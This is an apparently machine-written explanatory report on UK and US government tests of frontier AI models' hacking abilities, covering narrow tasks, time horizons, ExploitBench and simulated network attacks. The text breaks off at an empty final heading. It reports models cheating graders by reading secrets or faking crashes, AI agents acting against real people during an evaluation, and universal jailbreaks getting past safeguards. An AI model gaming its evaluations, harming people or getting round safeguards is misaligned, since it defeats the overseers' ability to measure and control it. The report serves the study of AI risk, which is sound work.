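# Cyber-offence tests of frontier AI models, and what restricting one model changes

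## What is being tested, by whom, and why does restricting one model matter?

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time, can find security flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Security staff can use this skill to fix the flaws, but criminals can use it to break in. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), therefore test new models on hacking tasks, often before the public can use them. The models have improved quickly since early 2024, when the best of them could barely complete beginners' exercises. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes how two models from the US company OpenAI took over a simulated network even though the testers had not planted a way through it.

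Developers and governments have begun to withhold or restrict individual models because of these abilities. The protection this gives depends partly on the restricted model and partly on the other models an attacker could use.

### Flaws, break-ins and repairs

Suppose a manufacturer sells the same front-door lock to a hundred thousand households, and a thin strip of plastic, pushed in at the right angle, will open it. The weak latch is a *vulnerability*, which is a flaw in a product or its set-up that lets someone do what the owner did not intend. A key left under the doormat is also a vulnerability, because the set-up is flawed even if the lock is sound. The strip of plastic and the method of using it are the *exploit*. When the manufacturer learns of the flaw, it sends every customer a new latch. This is the *patch*, and it protects only the households that install it. If a burglar finds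 the weak latch before the manufacturer does, the flaw is a *zero-day*, because the manufacturer has had no days to repair it. Software differs from locks mainly in scale, since one program may run on millions of machines and a working exploit takes no effort to copy.

Models now find zero-days during ordinary testing. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI tested its model Astra on 20 known, severe vulnerabilities, the model also discovered two unknown ones and used them as steps in a longer exploit. OpenAI said it was disclosing both to the software's maintainers so they could write patches.

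A single exploit rarely gives an attacker control of an organisation's whole network. The attacker usually starts with reconnaissance, learning which machines and services the organisation exposes to the outside, and then gets in through a flaw in one of those machines or with a stolen password. The first machine reached may be an unimportant one, such as an employee's laptop, with few rights over anything else. From there the attacker explores the internal network, acquires more passwords and greater rights, and moves from machine to machine towards the systems that manage everyone's accounts. Each move gives the defenders another chance to notice. An attacker who reaches and controls the account systems controls the network, and can copy its data or lock its owners out.

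The institutes run two kinds of test. A *narrow task* covers a single skill, such as finding and exploiting one flaw. A *cyber range* is a simulated network on which the model must carry out the linked steps of an attack. The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) ranges start after the attacker has gained a foothold in the network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that narrow tasks were not enough because real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours, days or weeks.

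### The two institutes

Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, announced AISI at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It was originally called the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued for founding it on the grounds that companies study the safety of their own systems but to no common standard, and that tests bearing on national security need very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. Hacking fits that description well, because a tester has to know what a hostile state's hackers can already do to judge how much a model would help them.

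The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The government announced the move in July 2026 along with a plan to abolish the technology ministry, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It has no regulatory power, so it can advise companies to fix a fault or delay a release but cannot force them to.

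CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. The commerce secretary has made it the main US government contact for companies that want their AI systems tested. It is the smaller of the two, with funding of about $10 million for the year, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report. It had nonetheless completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its independence has since come into question. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, says the centre's officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. It also calls the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence,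 apparently a new name.

Both institutes need developers' consent to test closed models, which people can reach only through the developer. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with OpenAI and with Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, as a voluntary collaboration. CAISI has had agreements with the same two companies since 2024 and has renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

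President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, followed this pattern by setting up a voluntary framework for national-security assessments and ruling out any compulsory licence before release (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). The order asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before releasing them to the public (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The administration finished the framework in August but had still not published the text in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not check what it asked of companies.

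Testers often receive an unfinished model. Developers save a model at intervals while they train it, and each saved version is a *checkpoint*. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested one checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and a newer one later. The newer checkpoint completed a simulated attack that the earlier one had failed to complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that large jumps in ability do not always need a new release. A published score therefore applies to a particular checkpoint on a particular date, and the product with the same name may have changed since.

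Developers also often hand over models with their *safeguards* reduced or removed. Safeguards are the measures that stop a released model from giving harmful help: training it to refuse, screening its input and output with separate programs called classifiers, and monitoring users' accounts. An institute needs them reduced or removed to measure the model's ability, because if the model refuses to attack a test network, the institute can't tell whether it could have succeeded.

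Accounts differ on how much the institutes learn about how the models are made. AISI says it has privileged access to companies' development approaches, but The Star reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained and created.

AISI and CAISI publish only some of their results. AISI releases success rates, charts of progress, descriptions of its methods and some of its testing software. It withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. A developer who knew a test in detail could also tune a model to it, which the trade body techUK (2024) gave as a reason for secrecy about methods. The same briefing stressed that AISI did not intend its evaluations to label models "safe" or "unsafe". CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings,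 and some of the models it has evaluated remain unreleased.

In August 2026, AISI also disclosed a failure in one of its own cyber evaluations. AI agents (models that act over many steps with little supervision) had taken sustained action against real people after testers gave them internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls, and was able to resume most of its work by 1 October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

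### Capability, deployed behaviour and harm

News reports about these tests often run together what a model can do, what its public version will do, and how much damage follows.

*Capability* is what a model can achieve when someone directs it to attack without restrictions. The institutes measure this, but their figures tend to underestimate it. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute describes raising a leading model's score on a set of development tasks by nearly 10 percentage points without changing the model. Its staff improved the *scaffold*, meaning the tools and instructions that surround the model. A larger token budget, which lets a model read and write more text in each attempt, also raises scores.

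*Deployed behaviour* is what an ordinary user gets from the released version, with its safeguards on. It can differ widely from what the model does with them off. With its cyber safeguards disabled, GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's hardest range in every run it completed. With safeguards on, it refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own collection of cyber *jailbreaks*, techniques for getting help that a model's safeguards should block. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Both refusal figures come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which also describes a stricter setting for accounts the company considers higher risk.

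A high refusal rate doesn't make a model secure, because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one technique that works. As of December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a *universal* jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The effort needed varied widely. For two models released six months apart, an expert seeking help with biological misuse needed 10 minutes to get past one set of safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the other. AISI found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (an R² of 0.097, meaning differences in ability accounted for about a tenth of the differences in resistance). It attributed the strength of safeguards mostly to the work that companies put into them.

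For an *open-weight* model, the distinction between capability and deployed behaviour nearly disappears. Anyone can download the model's parameters (the numbers that make it work), run it on a private machine, and easily remove its trained refusals. The developer has no accounts to monitor and cannot recall the copies.

*Harm* is the damage to real people and organisations, and it depends on factors that no test of a model includes. Someone has to want to attack, the target has to be vulnerable, and the defenders have to miss the intrusion or respond too late. Whether the target is vulnerable may depend on whether its staff installed last month's patches. The defenders may also be using an equally capable model to find the flaws first. The AI Security Institute's early ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute declined to say whether Mythos Preview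 could attack a well-defended system.

Restricting a model changes who can use it and on what terms, but its capability stays the same. The purpose is to reduce harm, and whether a restriction achieves this depends on what else attackers can use.

### One model among several

Four events in 2026 made this a practical question. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete a simulated attack on a company network, according to the AI Security Institute. In June the US Department of Commerce required export licences for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after researchers found that users could get round the models' safeguards. Mills calls this the first direct use of US export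 controls on a model's weights. In July Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, completed the same simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and Moonshot then released the model's weights for download, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

The intuitive case for the June order is that removing a dangerous tool must help. Attackers differ in skill and patience, and some will give up or do less damage without the best tool. Delay also helps because it gives defenders time to find and patch flaws. The AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it cheaply. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems lengthen this buffer.

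The opposing intuition is that attackers will use another model. If a rival company's model does the same job, they can switch to it when Anthropic's is restricted. If no rival will serve them, they can wait for a free model to catch up. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best downloadable models four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking ability, and nobody can withdraw a downloadable model once it is released. On this view, the order changes little except which model an attacker uses. It may even make matters worse, because defenders who obey the restriction lose a tool that attackers can replace.

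## How do the institutes measure single hacking skills?

Whether attackers can replace one model with another depends on how well each model can hack. The institutes measure this partly with narrow tasks whose answers a computer can check. AISI has its own suite of these tasks and converts the results into a time horizon. CAISI uses several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, and combines the results into a single score.

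### AISI's narrow tasks

AISI's narrow tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, a format from hacking competitions. The tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, where only someone who has broken into the target can read it. The model passes if it returns the right text, so nobody has to judge the quality of its work.

The full suite has 96 tasks. Some test reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Others involve breaking into websites, defeating weak encryption, or finding a flaw in a piece of software and writing an exploit for it. AISI sorts the tasks into four levels according to the experience a person would need. To compare new models with old ones it uses a subset of 70 tasks, which the AI Security Institute breaks down as follows:

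| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, such as a data analyst's, but little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | Roughly 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

AISI gives a recent model five attempts at each task and reports the average success rate, so a model that solves a task in two of its five attempts scores 40% on it. The expert-level score in the subset is based on only 40 attempts, five at each of eight tasks, so a single task accounts for an eighth of the score.

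Each attempt has a budget of either 2.5 million or 50 million tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a larger budget, a model can study the target for longer and recover from more failed ideas. The budget could affect which models look equal, so AISI repeated its comparison of open-weight and closed models with 50 million tokens on all 96 tasks. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed model.

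The AI Security Institute reports that its best scaffold reached a 25% success rate on a set of development tasks with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. A score on the narrow tasks therefore depends on the scaffold and the token budget as well as the model.

Models have improved greatly since 2023 under any of these settings. The best models succeeded at apprentice tasks less than 9% of the time in late 2023 and 50% of the time by late 2025. A larger budget can't explain that rise, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) kept the limit for apprentice tasks at 2.5 million tokens throughout. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time. That result used the 50-million-token budget, so it isn't directly comparable with the apprentice figures.

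### How AISI makes a time horizon

Percentages at four levels are awkward to track over time because each level eventually reaches 100%, and there is no obvious way to combine progress on apprentice tasks with progress on expert ones. A time horizon puts all the tasks on one scale, based on how long each takes a skilled person. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software engineering.

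AISI first works out how long each task takes a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks. For the rest, it relies on experts' estimates, which could be too high or too low. It then runs the model on every task, with a simple scaffold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and records how often the model succeeds.

Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. In METR's method, a smooth curve describes this decline:

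p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a human expert, and p(t) is the model's chance of success. The task length at which the model succeeds half the time is h, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the values of h and b that best fit the model's results.

The last step is to choose a success rate and read the matching length off the curve. AISI now mostly uses 80%. Solving p(t) = 0.8 gives t = h / 4^(1/b), so if b were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon. Two published horizons are directly comparable only if they use the same success rate.

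Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), this means that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite. The model itself may need more or less time than the experts. The figure is also an average over very different tasks, since models fail at some tasks that people finish quickly and have no trouble with others that people find hard.

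AISI estimates the uncertainty in the horizon by resampling. It draws a new set of tasks and attempts at random from the real results, fits the curve again, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the horizon changes a lot between draws, it depends heavily on which tasks happened to be in the suite.

Other researchers have built time horizons from different human times. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) used a public hacking competition held in March 2025, for which 8,129 human teams registered. It took its human times from the top 1% of teams and used a 50% success rate. Competitions are a cheap source of human times, but the fastest teams at a large event are probably quicker than the experts a government institute hires and times.

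### Doubling times

To measure how fast models are improving, AISI also tracks how the best horizon changes as new models appear. It fits an exponential curve, which assumes that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) each year.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year, at both the 50% and 80% success rates. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) appeared. Over two years, the horizon would grow eightfold at the slower rate and about 34-fold at the faster one.

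Two other estimates are close to AISI's later one. AISI calculated that METR's results on software tasks implied a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's method to hacking with the help of ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

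| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, hacking, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

These estimates rest on a small number of models, so a single unusual one could distort them. AISI tested this by leaving out each model in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to growth of 7.6 to 5.3 times a year. The upward trend is therefore well supported, though its exact rate remains uncertain. AISI warns that the curve describes past results and is not a forecast.

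### Why the method broke down

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, did much better than predicted by the trend of time horizons doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a horizon of 16 minutes would take about 23 months to reach eight hours. Mythos Preview appeared about six months after Sonnet 4.5, and it solved every task in AISI's suite that takes an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. Comparing these two models somewhat exaggerates the pace of progress, because Sonnet 4.5 was already behind the best models of its time at hacking.

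AISI had only six tasks of that length, and the longest took 12 hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under the 2.5-million-token cap, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. Testers call a suite *saturated* when the best models solve nearly everything in it.

When a model saturates the suite, its time horizon can't be estimated well, because fitting the curve requires failures. If a model succeeds on short tasks and fails on long ones, the results show roughly where its success rate falls below 80%. If it almost never fails, that point is beyond the longest task, and the data can't show where. Models with horizons of 15 and 150 hours would get nearly the same results on a suite whose longest task takes 12 hours. This is why AISI's published horizons for the two models have very large upper error bars. The six long tasks are the weakest part of the suite also because only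 a few human experts have timed runs on them.

AISI says that without the token cap, models succeed so often that a time horizon becomes impossible to calculate. The cap delayed this problem and keeps the models comparable, but it also makes them look weaker than they are, especially the newest ones, which make the best use of extra tokens. In summer 2026 AISI reported that raising compute limits changes how fast the frontier appears to move. A doubling time measured under a fixed cap could therefore differ from one measured without a cap, even for the same models and tasks.

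AISI announced no newer doubling time in the posts it listed up to 25 November 2026. In May it had said it was too early to tell whether the April models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and that it was building harder tests. Its latest results, published on 1 December, come from a cyber range instead of the narrow suite. The figure of 4.7 months therefore describes progress up to February 2026 and does not include the models that have caused most concern since.

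### CAISI's benchmarks

CAISI has changed its hacking benchmarks as models improved. In December 2025 it published scores on two of them: CVE-Bench, which uses known flaws in web applications, and Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored almost the same on CVE-Bench (65.6% and 66.7%), but GPT-5 scored much higher on Cybench (73.5% against 46.9%), so a single benchmark can miss a large difference between models.

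By spring 2026 CAISI was using a harder benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, which it built from 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges on a cybersecurity platform that Arizona State University developed. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI reported that GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the challenges, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 46%, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini solved 32%, so better models could still score higher. The models had a budget of one million tokens, which CAISI weights by its own formula, so these scores are not comparable with AISI's percentages.

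### ExploitBench

Even with harder challenges, capture-the-flag scoring gives zero to a model that gets most of the way to an exploit, the same score as a model that never found the flaw. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, object that many existing tests make the opposite mistake by counting a crash as success, although crashing a program is far easier than taking control of it. Their benchmark records how far each attempt gets.

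ExploitBench's 41 tasks use real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly code in Google's Chrome browser. V8 runs on billions of devices and has unusually strong defences, which all stay on during the test. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw in the set, even though the flaws are already public. The model receives a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixes it. ExploitBench thus measures the ability to turn a known flaw into an exploit, and a high score is not evidence that a model can discover new flaws. This ability matters in practice because an attacker can read a patch and use the flaw against people who have not installed it.

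Lee and Brumley define 16 milestones on the way to a full exploit and group them into five tiers. For three of the models, the table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model took to each tier. It lists the top tier's two milestones separately.

| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggers the flaw, for example with a crash | 37 | 27 | 24 |
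| Manipulates memory inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Reaches memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Redirects the program | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Runs code of the attacker's choice | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The sandbox is a walled-off area of memory that limits the damage a flaw can do. Four of the nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, could manipulate memory inside it but rarely or never got out. Four weaker models mostly stopped a stage earlier, because they could trigger a flaw but seldom use it to control memory. The last stage, *arbitrary code execution*, gives the attacker control of the program. A pass-or-fail test of code execution would have given GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 a zero, the same score as the weakest model, which rarely got beyond running the faulty code. Scoring each stage shows that they were well ahead of that model and how far they were behind Mythos Preview.

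A program checks every milestone, so the grade never depends on the model's own account of its work. To test whether an exploit can read memory, the program stores a random number and checks that the exploit returns it. Each check runs three times with different random values, and the exploit must pass all three. Early versions let models cheat by reading the grader's secrets from disk or faking a crash, but Lee and Brumley closed both routes. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had also found cheating in all of its own cyber capability evaluations.

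ExploitBench also limits effort differently from AISI's suite. Each attempt lasts at most 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley rejected a cap on cost because prices differ between companies, and a cap on time because some companies' servers are slower. They did not cap tokens either, since some models write about three times as much per turn as others. Attempts with the same number of turns can therefore differ widely in cost. An average attempt by Mythos Preview cost $204, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5 and $30 for Opus 4.7.

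Each model had three attempts at each flaw, and a milestone counted if any attempt reached it. Mythos Preview's 18 full exploits are therefore flaws it fully exploited at least once, whereas AISI's averages measure how often a model succeeds. On the flaws that Mythos Preview fully exploited, it typically succeeded in two of the three attempts.

Lee and Brumley also varied the software around the models. When a program sent GPT-5.5 automatic reminders to submit its partial work and keep going, the model could manipulate memory inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13. The same reminders halved the figure for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 16 to 8, partly because more of its attempts ended early in technical errors. With OpenAI's own command-line tool, GPT-5.5 achieved code execution on one flaw, the only time a publicly available model in the study did so. These gains are useful to an attacker,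 but they are small compared with the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

That gap soon stopped separating one model from all the rest. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), the most capable models achieved code execution on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The open-weight model Kimi K3 achieved it on none but earned a score for the lower stages.

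### One scale for several benchmarks

Simply adding up a model's scores on several benchmarks would be misleading, because 50% on a hard test may be more impressive than 80% on an easy one. CAISI instead combines the results with *item response theory*, a method that psychologists developed for exams. When students sit papers of different difficulty, the method can use their answers to estimate both each student's ability and each question's difficulty. CAISI treats the models as students and the tasks as questions.

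The version it uses gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50% chance of solving it. A computer calculates the abilities and difficulties that best match the whole table of successes and failures. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well.

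The formula is easier to use when written as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). If one model has higher ability than another, its odds are higher by the same factor on every task, easy or hard. CAISI scales ability so that 400 points correspond to a factor of ten in the odds. A lead of D points therefore multiplies the odds by 10^(D/400). A 200-point lead multiplies them by the square root of ten, about 3.16, which CAISI rounds to three.

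A 200-point lead multiplies the odds of success by about three, which raises the success rate most on tasks that the weaker model can sometimes but not reliably do. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model with 200 more points has odds of 3.16 to 1 and succeeds 76% of the time, and one with 400 more points succeeds 91% of the time. If the weaker model solves a task 10% of the time, the same leads give success rates of 26% and 53%. If it solves a task 90% of the time, they give 97% and 99%.

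Some of CAISI's published scores cover much more than hacking. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and Opus 4.6 at 999, a lead of 261 points, or about 4.5 times the odds. Those scores give equal weight to five fields, including mathematics and natural science, so hacking contributes only a fifth. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 used a separate scale for cyber tasks alone, but the models did not all take the same tests. Kimi K3's position came entirely from ExploitBench, while the other models were placed using a wider range of tasks, so Kimi K3's error bars are larger.

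The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. That can fail, as with GPT-5 and Opus 4, which were level on web flaws but far apart on capture-the-flag tasks. A combined score would put GPT-5 ahead without showing that an attacker targeting websites could use either. Saturation is a problem here too. If a model solved every task, its best-fitting ability would be infinite, for the same reason that AISI's time horizons lost their upper limit. CAISI can postpone this by adding harder benchmarks, and the shared scale lets it keep the old results.

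### Private benchmarks

Some of the tests behind CAISI's scores are not public, so outsiders can't rerun them, look for faulty tasks, or check that they treat all developers' models fairly. Critics can object that outsiders have to take the results on trust. This objection is stronger when a US government body ranks American models above Chinese ones.

CAISI uses private tests mainly because of contamination. Once tasks and their solutions are on the internet, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then remember answers instead of working them out. A developer can also choose which public benchmarks to report. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as US models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it resembled one released eight months earlier.

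CAISI says it committed to its full set of benchmarks beforehand and did not pick them based on the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a public science test to check that it had set the model up properly. These precautions reasonably answer the charge of picking favourable tests, but they do not let an outsider check whether particular tasks or their grading are faulty.

The dispute is narrower for hacking. The two tests that CAISI named as held out in the DeepSeek evaluation cover abstract reasoning and software engineering. The assessment of Kimi K3 used public and private benchmarks, but its detailed results on exploits came from ExploitBench, whose code is public. Anyone can run that benchmark on Kimi K3's downloadable weights. Checking the US models is harder because the institutes tested them with safeguards disabled, while the public versions have them switched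 on.

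## How do they measure an attack on a whole network?

Narrow tasks and ExploitBench measure whether a model can do one thing, such as turning a known flaw into a working exploit. On a cyber range, the model has to carry out many steps in a workable order, and most of them depend on what it found in earlier steps. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's ranges in April 2026.

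### Why single tasks were not enough

AISI began by adapting public capture-the-flag challenges and later built its own networks. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the public challenges were unrealistic, were too simple for advanced models, and poorly represented defenders' monitoring. AISI wanted ranges with a mix of operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools, but its first published ranges had no defensive tools.

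Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran into a similar problem. Its benchmark, *CyScenarioBench*, is based on the observation that models often do well at individual tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk from real operations. But the failures it describes seem to show that these tests overestimate the risk, because a model that passes all of them but cannot combine the skills looks more dangerous than it is.

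An attack with many steps is hard to complete because each step is another chance to fail. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model succeeds at each one 95% of the time, and a single failure ends the attack. The model then completes the whole attack only 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 99% per step, it completes the attack 72% of the time. If the 95% model can notice each failure and retry that step once, with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 99.75% and it completes the attack 92% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first. Still, the ability to notice and repair mistakes can matter more than a small improvement in any one skill, and a test that ends after one task barely measures that ability.

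Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 self-contained challenges at least once, but its average success rate on CyScenarioBench's full attack scenarios was 59%. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because a challenge counts as solved after one success, while every failed attempt lowers an average success rate.

### How a range works

A range is made up of *hosts*, the individual computers on a network, such as laptops and servers. In AISI's ranges the hosts are virtual, meaning software imitates each computer. The hosts belong to *subnets*, groups of machines that can reach one another directly. Traffic between subnets passes through a device that can block it, so an attacker who controls a laptop in one subnet may have to find a machine with access to the next.

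The model acts through a simple agent program. It reasons in writing, runs a command and reads the result, then repeats this cycle until it reaches the goal or runs out of budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses results from one of AISI's ranges, describes the rest of the set-up. The model has some extra hacking software and the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system that security testers use. A long attempt produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the agent program replaces older parts of the record with shorter versions.

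In its early ranges, AISI deliberately left a weak route through the network, so the testers knew a solution existed and could divide it into steps. They could then report the average number of steps each model completed and the number of attempts in which it completed them all.

The average counts partial progress, much as ExploitBench's tiers do, so it can distinguish between two models that both fail. But it weights every step equally, although one step may take an expert minutes and another several hours. The number of full completions is closer to what an attacker cares about, but it is zero for every model below a certain level. AISI's charts also mark milestones in the attack, which are easier to interpret than a count of steps.

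Each attempt on a range has a budget of up to 100 million tokens, which is 40 times the cap AISI uses for its time horizons and twice the larger budget for its narrow tasks.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 hosts in four subnets. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* groups into nine milestones. The attack involves reconnaissance, exploiting flaws, stealing login details, moving from host to host, and reverse engineering. The final objective is to copy sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, compared with 12 hours for the longest task in its narrow suite.

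In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all 10. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. In May, the institute reported that GPT-5.5 had also completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per attempt, and most of its lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three attempts it completed. Those three contributed 96 of roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. When Mythos Preview failed, it typically got only a little further than Opus 4.6.

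Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model would succeed in the long run. With 3 successes in 10, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. With 6 successes, it runs from about 26% to 88%. The ranges overlap widely, so these results alone are weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better at this particular attack.

A 30% success rate is also more useful to an attacker than it may sound. If attempts are independent, five of them give an 83% chance of at least one success. In AISI's test, a failed attempt doesn't affect the next one, but on a real network it might alert the defenders.

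### Cooling Tower

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, covers *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines. It also includes some ordinary office systems, which attackers often have to get through first.

The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview did not complete the range because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. The AI Security Institute therefore warned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. When an attempt at a long test stops early, the testers learn little about how the model would have handled the later steps.

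The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model, including the earlier checkpoint, had completed it before, so this is better evidence of improvement than the rise from 3 to 6 completions on The Last Ones. By May 2026, one model had completed both of AISI's ranges, although not reliably.

Other researchers still found models unreliable in June. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, tested leading AI systems on several open ranges. The systems could exploit real flaws in websites, make progress through company-like networks, and get past some defences on individual machines. They also found vulnerabilities that the benchmark had not included. However, they missed less obvious ways in, struggled with long chains of steps after the first break-in, and produced very different results from one run to the next.

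### What a larger token budget buys

The AI Security Institute (AISI) plots the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones against tokens used. Models completed more steps as they used more tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit. AISI expects it would have completed more steps with a higher limit.

Extra tokens help partly because they allow more retries, as in the arithmetic above, but retries help only if the model learns from a failure or at least tries something different. A model that keeps repeating the same mistake can use millions of tokens without making progress, which may be one reason recent models gain more from larger budgets than older ones do.

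A failure on a range shows only that the model could not finish within the test's budget. An attacker with a larger budget might succeed with the same model.

The older models' curves are less certain at high budgets because AISI ran fewer long attempts with them. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, made 15 attempts with up to 10 million tokens but only five with up to 100 million. A bend in its curve at 10 million tokens could therefore come from the smaller sample. AISI gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 no more than 10 million tokens, so its results do not show how those models would have performed with 100 million.

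*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* records how many tokens a model has used when it reaches each milestone. If a model reaches its fourth milestone after 20 million tokens and its fifth after 60 million, that single attempt shows roughly what it would have achieved under several different token caps. This avoids running a separate test for each cap, but the analysis still rests on only five attempts per model.

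### Zero Energy

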